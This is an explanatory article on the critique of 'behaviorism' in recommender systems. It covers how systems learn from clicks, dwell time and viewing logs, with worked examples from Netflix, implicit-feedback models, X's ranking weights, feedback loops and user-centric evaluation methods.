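# The critique of behaviorism in recommender systems that learn from clicks, dwell time and watch data

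## Ratings, clicks and what critics mean by behaviorism

A recommender system is software that picks, from a collection too large for anyone to look through, the items most likely to suit a particular person. Online shops use such systems to suggest products, and music services, news sites and social networks use them to decide what each user sees first. *Recommender Systems: A Primer* (2023) compares the task to a search without a typed query, in which the software has to work out the request from data about the user and their situation.

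Most of the data that recommender systems learn from are records of what people do. A typical service logs clicks, purchases and minutes watched, trains its recommender to predict them, and counts a new version as better if users then click, buy or watch more. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers in the field have objected to this practice, which they call behaviorism. They argue that behavior alone cannot show what people want, and that designers should try to infer the mental states behind it and also ask people directly.

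Netflix is a useful running example because it has used both ratings and logs, and its staff have written about the change. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who worked at the company, described a home page of about 40 rows with up to 75 titles in each. A typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, so the order of titles matters a great deal. Members found two-thirds of what they watched, measured in hours, on that page. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that the recommender influenced about 80% of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest.

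A recommender system can draw on two kinds of data. Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a survey answer, a "not interested" mark or a written request. Implicit feedback is a record of users' ordinary actions, such as clicks, purchases and watch time. A thumbs-up is physically a click, but it counts as explicit because the user makes it to express a judgment. According to *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025), explicit feedback is clear but scarce, since most users do not regularly rate things. Implicit feedback is abundant but hard to interpret. A click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a member may have left a film unplayed because she disliked the look of it or because it never appeared on her screen.

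### From star ratings to viewing logs

The early systems relied on explicit feedback. GroupLens, which researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota built in 1994, helped readers choose articles on Usenet, a worldwide network that then had more than 8,000 discussion groups. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted a reader's score for a new article from the scores of people who had agreed with that reader before. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, were already concerned about the effort of rating. In a pilot of an earlier version, endorsing an article meant opening a menu and a window, which took only seconds but still longer than moving on to the next article, so they reduced it to a single keystroke or click. Their software also timed how long people spent on each article, but the prediction servers did not yet use those times.

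Others had the same idea at about the same time. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995), from the research company Bellcore, starts from the observation that people without first-hand knowledge do well to choose what like-minded people have chosen successfully. MovieLens, a film recommender from the Minnesota group, also used ratings its users typed in, and its published ratings became a standard dataset for researchers.

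This line of work peaked with a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, offering a million dollars to the first team that could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. *Recommender Systems—Beyond Matrix Completion* (Jannach, Resnick and colleagues, 2016) reports that Netflix released 100 million ratings for training, more than 5,000 teams registered, and the company awarded the prize in 2009.

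By then Netflix was moving from DVDs to streaming. When it mailed out DVDs, a star rating was its main evidence that a member had watched a film. With streaming, it could record viewing automatically. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt list the data it could now collect, including the titles each member watches, the device, the time of day, where on the page the member found the title, and which recommendations the member saw and passed over. *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account by the Netflix engineer Amatriain, adds searches, scrolling, mouse movements and the time spent on a page. It calls the prediction of ratings a "proxy question" that Netflix chose because it was easy to measure. Netflix adopted two algorithms from an early stage of the contest, but judged that the further gains from the winning entry, a blend of hundreds of models, did not justify the engineering work.

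A scarcity of ratings is the usual explanation for the field's turn to logs. *A Connection-Centric Survey of Recommender Systems Research*, from the early 2000s, attributed implicit methods to users' "pervasive reluctance" to rate what they received. Logs require no effort from users and grow with every visit. But Netflix's experience suggests that scarcity was only part of the reason. Variety reported in March 2017 that the company had at one point held over 10 billion star ratings, and that more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. Todd Yellin, then a vice president there, said Netflix demoted the stars because members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more often.

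Logs predicted what people would do next better than ratings did. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) concede this in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, the paper that gave the critique its name, and quote Amatriain's verdict that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) say in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that companies have widely dropped rating-based systems because they predict behavior less well. But past viewing has a built-in advantage over a judgment about quality when the test is predicting future viewing, so the result doesn't show which of the two is closer to what the user wants.

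In April 2017 Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs to get more explicit feedback. Liedtke (2017) reported that the company was dissatisfied with the amount of feedback from its 94 million subscribers, and Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* announced that ratings activity had risen by 200% in tests of the new buttons. The same notice introduced a "% Match" score beside each title, described as based solely on the member's "viewing habits and behavior". The predicted star rating had estimated how the member would judge the title after watching it.

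Much of the industry made a similar move. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) at the music service Spotify write that the shift from ratings to implicit signals came when people began to use the web on their phones. They say that evaluation in the field still relies on clicks, dwell time (how long a user stays on an item) and conversions (purchases or other actions a seller wants).

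### What the label covers

In this literature, behaviorism means building and judging recommenders from user behavior alone. Ekstrand and Willemsen considered it the dominant approach in the field in 2016. In their account, developers prefer implicit feedback to ratings, evaluate systems with tests of user activity instead of surveys or close study of users' experience, and disregard stated preferences that behavior contradicts.

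The standard way to evaluate a recommender system is the A/B test, a randomized experiment in which different groups of users get different versions of the product. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, Netflix typically ran each test for two to six months and compared hours viewed and subscriptions cancelled. They argue, with some force, that because Netflix earned its money from monthly fees and made cancelling easy, members who stayed must have been getting value from the service. But retention was already high and hard to improve. By their calculation, if half the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point takes roughly two million members in each group. Hours of viewing correlate strongly with retention and respond more readily to changes in the product, so Netflix measured those as well and built its algorithms to increase both. Netflix thus used viewing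 time as a proxy for retention, and retention as a proxy for value to the member, without having to ask members whether they valued the service.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt observe that customers ask for as much choice as possible and comprehensive search tools, but that what "actually works" is a few compelling choices, simply presented. They may well be right about the page layout, but they judge what "works" by the results of those same tests.

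Netflix has kept using explicit feedback alongside behavioral data, and in 2013 it also surveyed members about their tastes and used the answers to choose rows for the home page. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also say that, for some measures of behavior, they cannot tell which changes are improvements. For example, a shorter wait before a member presses play could mean better suggestions, but a longer one could mean that better information led her to skip a poor choice.

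The name comes from psychology. In 1913, John B. Watson urged psychologists to give up introspection and the study of consciousness and to make predicting and controlling behavior their goal. B. F. Skinner later accepted that people have thoughts and feelings, but he looked for the causes of behavior in the environment and in a history of rewards instead. Designers of recommender systems similarly take observable actions as their evidence, distrust self-reports, and aim to predict and influence what people do next.

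Watson and Skinner held a considered position on what a science of psychology should contain, whereas most recommender engineers have a working habit, adopted because logs are easy to collect and give good predictions. Very few of them would deny that users have minds. Amatriain, for example, writes that Netflix ranks titles by how likely a member is to "play and enjoy" them. Some engineers also build the mental state into the model. *MTRec* (2025) posits a "mental reward", a hidden quantity that summarizes the user's satisfaction with an item and that the recommender has to estimate. Skinner would have considered this quantity useless, but critics can still fairly make a narrower objection to such a model, which is that if actions are the only evidence for the quantity, calling it mental adds no information about the mind.

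A closer parallel is the economic idea of revealed preference, in which an observer infers what people want from what they choose, on the assumption that they choose what they want. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without any measure of felt satisfaction. His central condition was that a shopper's choices be consistent. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she should not, at other prices, buy B when she could have afforded A. An economist can check this from prices and purchases, without asking the shopper anything. Franklin and colleagues classify recommenders that learn from past behavior as a form of revealed preference. *MTRec* makes the assumption explicit by modeling the user as someone who acts to maximize her accumulated mental reward.

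Even this fit is imperfect. Samuelson's shopper faces known prices and a known set of affordable baskets, so if she chooses A when she could have afforded B, the economist can infer that she prefers A. A Netflix member chooses among the few titles she noticed on a page the recommender arranged, and she may share the account with her household.

Recent versions of the critique question this inference from action to preference. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that systems keep explicit, revisable hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions, and treat behavior as evidence for them, so that the system can explain what the user does as well as predict it. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) argues that existing methods predict the next action well but reduce a person's intent to a category label or a single reward number. Both papers disagree with mainstream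 engineers about how rich a model of the user should be, and they can do so without accusing them of denying that users have inner lives.

### Three things that "preference" can mean

The argument also depends on two kinds of preference besides revealed preference. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. A reflective preference is what the person would want after deliberation. Franklin and colleagues call this an idealized preference and describe the usual conditions for it as rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time.

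A Netflix member might say in a survey that she wants more documentaries, while her viewing log shows three or four episodes of situation comedies a night. If she had a weekend to think about how she spends her evenings, she might decide that she wants neither, and would rather watch one good film a week with her husband and keep the other nights free. The survey records her stated preference, which is for documentaries, and the log records her revealed preference, which is for comedies. Neither records her reflective preference, which is mostly for less television.

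The first half of this example is close to what Netflix found. Quartz reported that some subscribers gave higher ratings to titles they aspired to watch than to those they actually watched, which led to bad recommendations. It also reported that some took the stars as a measure of quality and rated titles by whether they thought them objectively good. A five-star rating for a documentary may therefore not contradict what a person watches, since they can think a film excellent without wanting to see it, or anything like it, after work.

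Deliberation can also favor the comedies. Our member might think the matter over and decide that comedies are just what she needs at the end of the day, in which case the log reflected her preference accurately and her survey answer described what she felt she ought to want. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, not in calm reflection. A designer who wants to serve reflective preferences still has to find out what they are for each person.

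For nearly all users, the viewing log is the fullest record a service has. The dispute over behaviorism is about how well anyone can use that record to infer what users want from what they do.

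## How a recommender learns from behavior alone

When a Netflix member finishes an episode of a comedy, the service logs her account, the title, the time and how much she watched. To train a recommender on these entries, engineers first choose a training target, the event the software should learn to predict, such as starting a title or finishing it. They then fit a model to millions of past cases to estimate the chance of that event for any member and title. If they want to account for several events, the model predicts each one and the software combines the predictions into one score with a weighted sum. The software sorts the titles by score and fills the screen from the top. The service logs how the member responds to that screen, and the engineers train the next version on those responses.

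This cycle runs without anyone asking the member anything, but the engineers must make assumptions about her, starting with what to conclude from the titles she never played.

### From a log to a ranking

Viewers can show dislike with a low rating, but a viewing log records only what they watched and leaves everything else blank. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky proposed a way to fill in the blanks. They were building a recommender for a digital television service that could not collect ratings, so they had only *r*, the number of times each household had watched each program. Watching 70% of a program gave an *r* of 0.7, and watching it twice gave 2.

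They did not treat *r* as a measure of liking. A viewer may see her favorite film once and a series she finds merely pleasant every week. A high *r* does make it more certain that she likes the program at all, so they derived two quantities from it, a preference *p* and a confidence *c*:

p = 1 if r > 0, and p = 0 if r = 0

c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and 40 worked well in experiments. The model represents each household and each program as a list of typically 20 to 200 numbers. To predict *p*, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training adjusts the lists to minimize the sum of c × (p − prediction)² over every household and every program, plus a penalty on large numbers that keeps the model from memorizing the log.

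Suppose a viewer has watched a comedy three times, given up on a documentary halfway through, and never played a third title. The model currently predicts 0.8 for all three.

| Program | r | p | c | Cost of predicting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 3 | 1 | 121 | 121 × 0.2² = 4.84 |
| Documentary | 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 21 × 0.2² = 0.84 |
| Film | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.8² = 0.64 |

The model counts the abandoned documentary as liked, but with about a sixth of the confidence it assigns to the comedy. Its prediction for the unplayed film is four times further off than its prediction for the documentary, but is penalized less because not playing a film is weak evidence of disliking it. The model can therefore give a high score to an unplayed film that similar viewers watched, and it recommends such films.

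Hu and colleagues trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes, using a logarithmic version of the confidence formula because some values of *r* were in the hundreds. The model then ranked the programs for the following week, leaving out any that a household had already seen. On average, the programs people went on to watch were 8.35% of the way down the model's list, compared with 16.46% for a popularity ranking and 50% for a random order. With lists of 100 numbers, removing the confidence weights worsened the average from 8.56% to 10.49%.

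In "Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets", Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky also adjusted their viewing data by hand. Many television sets stayed on one channel for hours, probably because the viewer had fallen asleep or was doing something else, so they halved the value of the third program after a channel change and cut the fifth to almost nothing. This added a guess about the viewer's state of mind to a system that otherwise uses only behavior. They conceded that predicting future behavior is "not the purpose of a recommender system", which should lead people to things they would not otherwise have found. They did not see how to evaluate that without detailed user studies and surveys.

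A second widely used rule avoids putting a number on the blanks. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out that the items a recommender must rank tomorrow are the ones the user has not touched, and that the usual training labels every one of them 0. A model flexible enough to fit those labels exactly would score them all 0 and could not rank them. Their method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, trains on pairs instead. The software takes an item *i* that the user chose and an item *j* that she did not, and assumes that she prefers *i*. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

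−ln σ(score of i − score of j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into an estimated probability that she prefers *i*. If the comedy scores 1.2 and the unplayed film 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, σ is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. At each step the software draws a user and a pair at random and raises the score of *i* relative to the other film's in proportion to 1 − σ. It therefore corrects this pair more than twice as strongly when the order is wrong as when it is right.

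The loss depends only on the difference between two items' scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The rule also gives no preference between two items that the user chose, so in its basic form it treats a film she loved the same as one she switched off after ten minutes. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the untouched items include both things she does not want and things she may want later. A Netflix member may never have heard of the film that she supposedly ranked below the one she watched. The same formula is used to train the reward models that score an AI assistant's answers, but there a person has usually seen both answers before picking one.

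### Many predictions, one score

A film service can manage with one or two targets, but people on a social network can like a post, reply to it, share it, report it or just stare at it. The usual solution is to predict each action separately and add up the predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

Each *P* is the estimated probability that this user will take that action on this post, and each *w* is a weight that the company sets. A company can also add a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question.

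Twitter, which became X in July 2023, is the best-documented example because it has published its code more than once. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by combining predictions of ten kinds of engagement. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge) adds weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

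These weights replaced an earlier set. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a file in the code that the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found. A reply was worth 27 retweets in that file and half as many in the revised list. Likes and "not interested" marks are explicit feedback, but the formula treats them like clicks, as events to predict.

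Accounts of Twitter's 2023 formula differ on whether it used dwell time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* concluded that Twitter apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling, and considered this a good choice because rewarding such pauses amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". Milli and colleagues include lingering for at least two minutes among the predicted actions. The two accounts are probably describing different behaviors. X's list of ranking signals, reproduced in Adobe's *The biggest updates in social media* (2025), includes clicking into the conversation under a tweet and staying for two minutes, which takes more intention than slowing down to look.

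X's published ranking formula now explicitly includes dwell time. X released a much larger body of code in August 2026, which included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Whether the user dwells at all has a weight of 0, but each predicted second of dwell time adds 0.004. A Business Insider reporter found the same values for replies and copied links, according to Social Media Today. Several Slashdot readers doubted that the live service uses the published settings, and outsiders cannot check.

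Scoring two posts with a simplified formula shows the effect of a single weight. The posts are a friend's photograph of her vegetable garden and a stranger's video of a car crash, and the formula uses only predicted likes, replies and seconds of dwell time. The predictions are invented, but the weights in the first score column are those of August 2026.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Predicted seconds | Score, dwell weight 0.004 | Score, dwell weight 0.008 |
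|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's garden | 0.20 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.232 | 0.264 |
| Car crash | 0.04 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.190 | 0.310 |

At the published weight on dwell time, the garden post ranks first. If an engineer doubles that weight, the crash post ranks first, and the order switches at a weight of about 0.006. The predictions are the same in both columns, so the order changed because someone decided to count each second of looking for more, not because the model learned anything new about the user.

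Some weights differ because of scale. Reports are very rare, so their tiny predicted probabilities need a large multiplier to affect the ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses this point to refute the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, since the weights apply to predictions about one viewer and not to counts of past actions. But rarity does not determine how many seconds of looking are worth one reply. A company could choose the weights by A/B test, keeping whichever set brings the most people back next month, but choosing return visits as the goal would still be a value judgment. X also adjusts the sum afterwards. For example, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, and by 0.625 if it is the second post by the same author.

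### Items nobody saw

For each request, X gathers a few thousand posts, scores them and shows 35. Every other post on the network has no entry in that user's log, and none of these missing entries is evidence of dislike. Hu and colleagues thought a more careful model would give missing entries different confidence levels, depending for instance on whether a TV program was on an obscure channel or aired at the same time as a favorite show. They used a single level for all missing entries because it saved much computation.

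Even an item that was on the screen may have gone unseen. People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, so items near the top collect more clicks whatever their merits, an effect known as position bias. A recommender that learns from raw clicks will then partly learn its own earlier ranking. In 2017 Thorsten Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel applied to search results a correction that statisticians had long used for uneven samples, called inverse propensity weighting. It begins by splitting a click into two parts:

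P(click) = P(user looks at the position) × P(click, if she looks)

The first factor is the propensity, the probability that a person looks at a given slot. Suppose 1,000 people open a page, 900 of them look at the first slot and 300 look at the fifth. The item in the first slot gets 180 clicks and the item in the fifth gets 90, so the fifth item seems half as attractive. Dividing each count by its propensity estimates how many clicks the item would have received if everyone had looked at it, which is 180 / 0.9 = 200 for the first item and 90 / 0.3 = 300 for the fifth. In training, each click on the first item therefore counts as about 1.1 clicks and each click on the fifth as about 3.3.

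A service can estimate the propensities by randomly swapping items between slots for a small share of visitors. Since the items are the same, a difference in clicks must come from the position. A click in a slot that one person in a hundred looks at counts a hundredfold, which makes the estimates noisy. Users may also click the top slot because they trust it, which the simple formula ignores. An item that is never shown has a propensity of zero and gets no clicks to reweight, so services have to show some items they would otherwise hold back. For example, X's published code can move one post up to around fifteenth place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has been seen fewer than 1,000 times.

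Even if all of this works perfectly, the engineer learns only that 30% of people would click the fifth item if they looked at it. They might click because it is what they came for, or because its headline promises something the article does not contain. Inverse propensity weighting corrects the estimate of what people would click, but it doesn't measure whether they would be glad they did. A perfectly corrected click model can therefore still put the car crash at the top.

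### Feedback loops and changing preferences

Because each version of a recommender learns from reactions to the previous one, small chance differences in early clicks can grow. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, depicts this loop as running from behavior to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behavior. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, and one in ten people who notice either will click it. On the first day 100 people see each video, and by luck one gets 12 clicks and the other 8. The software puts the luckier video in the first slot and the other in the fifth. Of the next 1,000 visitors, 900 notice the luckier video and 300 notice the other, so they get 90 and 30 clicks. The ratio of clicks has grown from 3:2 to 3:1, and the logged data seem to support the original ranking. An engineer can break the loop by correcting for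 position, which shows that each video has a click rate of 10% among people who notice it, but only if the second video stays on the screen.

The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, provides evidence that real people produce such loops. Participants listened to songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but the winners varied widely between identical copies of the setup. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a control condition, was a poor guide to its success. The experiment shows that a list ordered by behavior can create much of the popularity it appears to measure. It does not establish how strong the effect is in a personalized feed, because the site did not personalize its ranking.

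A stronger claim is that recommenders change what people want, as well as what they see and click. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system trained to maximize engagement has an incentive to do this, because making users more predictable improves its predictions. When its predictions improve, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the system has learned more about its users, the users have changed on their own, or the system has changed them in ways that raise its score.

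The strength of the incentive to change users' tastes depends on how the system is trained. Hu's and Rendle's rules fit past choices, and neither rewards the software for changing a user's tastes to increase engagement next month. A system trained to maximize a user's total engagement over many visits is rewarded for such a change. Choosing between versions by experiment could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In Netflix's months-long tests, for example, a version that slowly shifted members toward shows they watch in bulk would do well.

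The evidence that Ashton and Franklin cite for this mechanism comes from simulations, in which researchers decide how the simulated users change. Simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does. Outside simulations, the best-supported finding is that ranking changes behavior. According to Milli and colleagues, people in Twitter's own randomized experiments spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with a reverse chronological feed. In a separate study by Milli and colleagues, 806 users rated tweets from both kinds of feed, and the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking made them feel somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). The users reported this effect on their attitudes immediately after reading the tweets, so it may not have lasted.

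Later research, summarized by Milli and colleagues, found that YouTube users often reached politically extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This weakens the case for the best-known example of lasting change, in which YouTube's recommendations were suspected of drawing viewers step by step toward political extremes. Franklin and colleagues rely instead on a finding from psychology that people come to like things partly because they have done them. This makes it plausible that recommenders change preferences, although they admit that the effect on preferences is less evident than the effect on behavior.

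A change in a user's tastes is not always harmful. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he would presumably welcome a recipe service that changed his taste. They call this wish a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Some engineers have proposed penalizing a recommender for moving users' tastes away from what they would have become under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin object that this penalizes welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones, and that a designer can separate the two only by learning what users want their tastes to be.

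To find out how much recommenders change people's preferences, researchers would have to randomly assign users to different systems for months and then measure their tastes with something other than clicks in the feed, because a person whose feed fills up with crash videos will click on more of them even if her tastes haven't changed.

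## Why prediction accuracy was not enough, and how user experience came to be measured

Engineers usually test a new recommender on old data before they show it to anyone. They hide part of a log or a set of ratings, train the model on the rest, and score how well it predicts the hidden part. Researchers call this offline evaluation. It costs little and needs no live users, and other researchers can repeat it on the same dataset. The Netflix contest and Hu and colleagues' test on television viewing both used this method.

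A common score for predicted ratings is root mean square error (RMSE), the measure Netflix used. If a model predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars for films that a member rated 5, 3 and 4, its errors are 1, 0 and 2. The squared errors average 1.67, and the square root of that is 1.29 stars. RMSE penalizes a mistake about a film the member would hate as heavily as a mistake of the same size about a film she would love, although the system is likely to show her only the second film. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, who organized a workshop on evaluation in 2012, wrote that predicting hidden ratings was by far the dominant offline method. They also reported a general consensus that it was inadequate by itself, because users receive lists of items and not predicted ratings.

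Ranking scores address that complaint. A widely used one is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. In its simplest form, each hidden item in the recommended list adds 1 / log₂(position + 1) to a total. The amount added is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.43 for the fourth. The evaluator then divides the total by what a perfect ordering would give.

Suppose one week of a Netflix member's viewing log is withheld from two recommenders to test them. That week, she watched the new season of a comedy she follows and a hit film her coworkers were talking about. Recommender A ranks these titles first and fourth. Recommender B gives the same list but adds an obscure film at the top, one she has never heard of and would have loved.

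| | Positions of the titles she played | Credit | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 1 and 4 | 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 | 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88 |
| Recommender B | 2 and 5 | 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02 | 1.02 / 1.63 = 0.62 |

Recommender B scores much worse because the log has no record of her playing the obscure film, so the test counts it as a mistake. She would have found the comedy and the hit without help, so a model can score well by learning what people come across anyway. Hu and colleagues left out programs a household had already watched, which removes the easiest predictions but not the hit film. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) points out that reweighting the log does not solve the problem either, since it cannot correctly score an item the user never saw.

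### Bananas and the White Album

Some of the earliest objections came from people who had built the early systems. In 2004, Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, most of them from the Minnesota group behind MovieLens, reviewed the field's evaluation methods in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*. They noted that researchers kept reporting an average error of about 0.73 stars on film ratings, and that older algorithms did about as well when properly tuned. They doubted that users would notice a 0.01-star difference in error.

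The larger objection to relying on accuracy was that an accurate recommendation can be useless. A grocery recommender that suggests bananas to everyone will be right most of the time, because almost everyone buys bananas. But shoppers already know about bananas, and stores display them prominently. The Beatles' White Album is an even worse recommendation, since most music lovers who want it already own it and people rarely buy an album twice. A recommender scores well for such suggestions when it is tested by hiding a person's past purchases and checking whether it can predict them.

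One remedy they described is to divide the probability that this user will like an item by the probability that an average user will. In an invented example, a shopper has a 90% chance of liking bananas and the average is 85%, so the ratio is about 1.06. If she has a 40% chance of liking an obscure garage band and the average is 5%, the ratio is 8, and the band moves to the top. The list becomes less obvious but riskier, because she will probably dislike the band.

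Herlocker and colleagues also thought that the right measure depends on what a person uses the system for. A lawyer looking for precedents needs to find every relevant one. Many MovieLens and Amazon users were only browsing, and the interface might matter more to them than the algorithm. They argued that no offline test can determine whether people will prefer one system to another.

In *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), McNee, Riedl and Konstan called the focus on accuracy "detrimental to the field". They imagined a travel recommender that lists only places a person has already visited, correctly ordered by how much she enjoyed them. Its predictions would be accurate, but nobody would use it. They wanted researchers to judge a list as a whole instead of item by item, and to start from the user's needs.

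The accuracy debate was not yet an attack on behavioral data, because its objection also applied to star ratings. People can only rate what they have encountered, so a test that hides star ratings, like one that hides clicks, cannot measure how they would respond to anything else. The debate mostly taught later critics that when logged data cannot show whether a list of recommendations is good, researchers have to show the list to people and ask them.

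### A less accurate list that readers preferred

McNee and Konstan already had some evidence from such a study. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) began *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* with a common complaint about Amazon. The site offered one of them only books by Robert Heinlein, and another complained that all his suggestions were by Tolkien. Each suggestion was reasonable by itself, but a tenth Tolkien book adds little to a list that already has nine.

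Their algorithm takes the 50 books that an ordinary recommender ranks highest and builds a list of ten. It keeps the top book. For every later slot, it gives each remaining book two ranks, its original one and one for how much it differs from the books already chosen, and picks the book with the lowest value of

(1 − Θ) × original rank + Θ × dissimilarity rank

where Θ, between 0 and 0.9, sets the strength of the effect. With Θ at 0.4, a Tolkien book with an original rank of 2 and a dissimilarity rank of 30 scores 13.2. A travel book ranked 15th originally and 3rd for dissimilarity scores 10.2 and takes the slot. Ziegler and colleagues measured how alike two books were by their places in Amazon's subject categories.

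They applied this to two standard methods, using data from BookCrossing, a book-exchange community. User-based filtering, the GroupLens approach, relies on like-minded readers. Item-based filtering finds books that tend to appeal to the same readers as the books a person already likes. In the offline test, with 10,339 users and 361,349 ratings, they hid a quarter of each reader's books at a time. They measured precision, the share of the ten recommended books that were among the hidden ones, and recall, the share of the hidden books that made the list. Without diversification, precision was 3.64% for the item-based lists and 3.69% for the user-based ones. Both measures fell as diversification (Θ) increased, most steeply between 0.2 and 0.4, so an engineer judging by accuracy alone would have dropped the idea.

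They then surveyed 2,125 BookCrossing members. Each member saw one list of ten books from one of 12 versions (two methods at six levels of diversification), rated the individual books, and answered questions about the list as a whole. The average rating of individual books fell with diversification, as the offline test predicted. But readers of the item-based lists reported wider coverage of their interests, and their overall satisfaction was highest at Θ = 0.4, where on average no more than three of the ten books had changed. At Θ = 0.9, satisfaction was lower than with no diversification.

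The result is real but narrower than its reputation suggests. For user-based lists, diversification made no measurable difference to satisfaction. For item-based lists, the rise and fall in satisfaction was significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the customary 5%. Each of the 12 versions had about 177 readers, which is few for detecting small differences. The single-book ratings also coded interest from 1 to 4 but a book the reader had already read as 5. If those codes went into the averages, a list full of familiar books would have looked better than it was.

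Ziegler and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted overall satisfaction from the average book rating and the perceived range of the list. Satisfaction rose with both, more clearly with range (t = 19.5) than with ratings (t = 12.8), and together they explained about 30% of the variation in satisfaction between readers.

### Questionnaires that separate one impression from another

Which of two recommenders users rate higher can depend on what they are asked, so a single satisfaction question can miss differences between them. Herlocker and colleagues described a study by Swearingen and Sinha in which people liked Amazon better than a rival called MediaUnbound and were more willing to buy from it, but rated MediaUnbound as more useful and better at understanding their tastes. This was probably because Amazon recommended more things they already knew.

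Pu, Chen and Hu (2011), in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*, tried to standardize the questions put to users. In their questionnaire, ResQue, users agree or disagree with 32 statements covering 15 constructs. A construct is something, such as trust, that researchers cannot observe directly and instead estimate from the answers to one or more statements. ResQue arranges its constructs in four layers. The bottom layer covers perceived qualities of the system, such as whether the recommended items matched the user's interests or were new to her. The second covers beliefs, such as whether the recommender is useful and whether she feels in control of it. The third covers attitudes, including trust and overall satisfaction, and the top layer covers intentions, such as buying something or coming back. Pu, Chen and Hu used survey data to test whether statements meant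 to measure the same construct received consistent answers and whether the lower layers predicted the upper ones.

ResQue's layers let a designer find the cause of a complaint. Users who say they will not return may also say that the suggestions were accurate but that they could not tell why they were getting them. In that case, a better explanation would help more than a better algorithm. But ResQue's last layer records what users say they will do, which may differ from what they do.

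Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems*, connected the questionnaire to the log. Their framework is a chain with four main links:

- objective system aspects, meaning what the designer controls, such as the algorithm or the layout
- subjective system aspects, meaning how users perceive those features, for example whether they notice that the recommendations are good or varied
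- experience, meaning how users evaluate the process of choosing (was it difficult?), the system (is it effective?) and the outcome (are they happy with what they chose?)
- interaction, meaning what users do, as recorded in the log

Personal characteristics, such as a user's knowledge of films, and situational ones, such as what the user wants from the system that evening, can affect the user's perceptions, experience and behavior. Researchers using the framework choose the constructs that suit their study, write several statements for each rather than following a fixed set of questions, and predict which links should exist.

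They then fit the whole chain at once with structural equation modeling. One part of the model connects answers to constructs, and the other connects constructs to one another:

answer = λ × construct + error

perceived effectiveness = β × perceived quality + error

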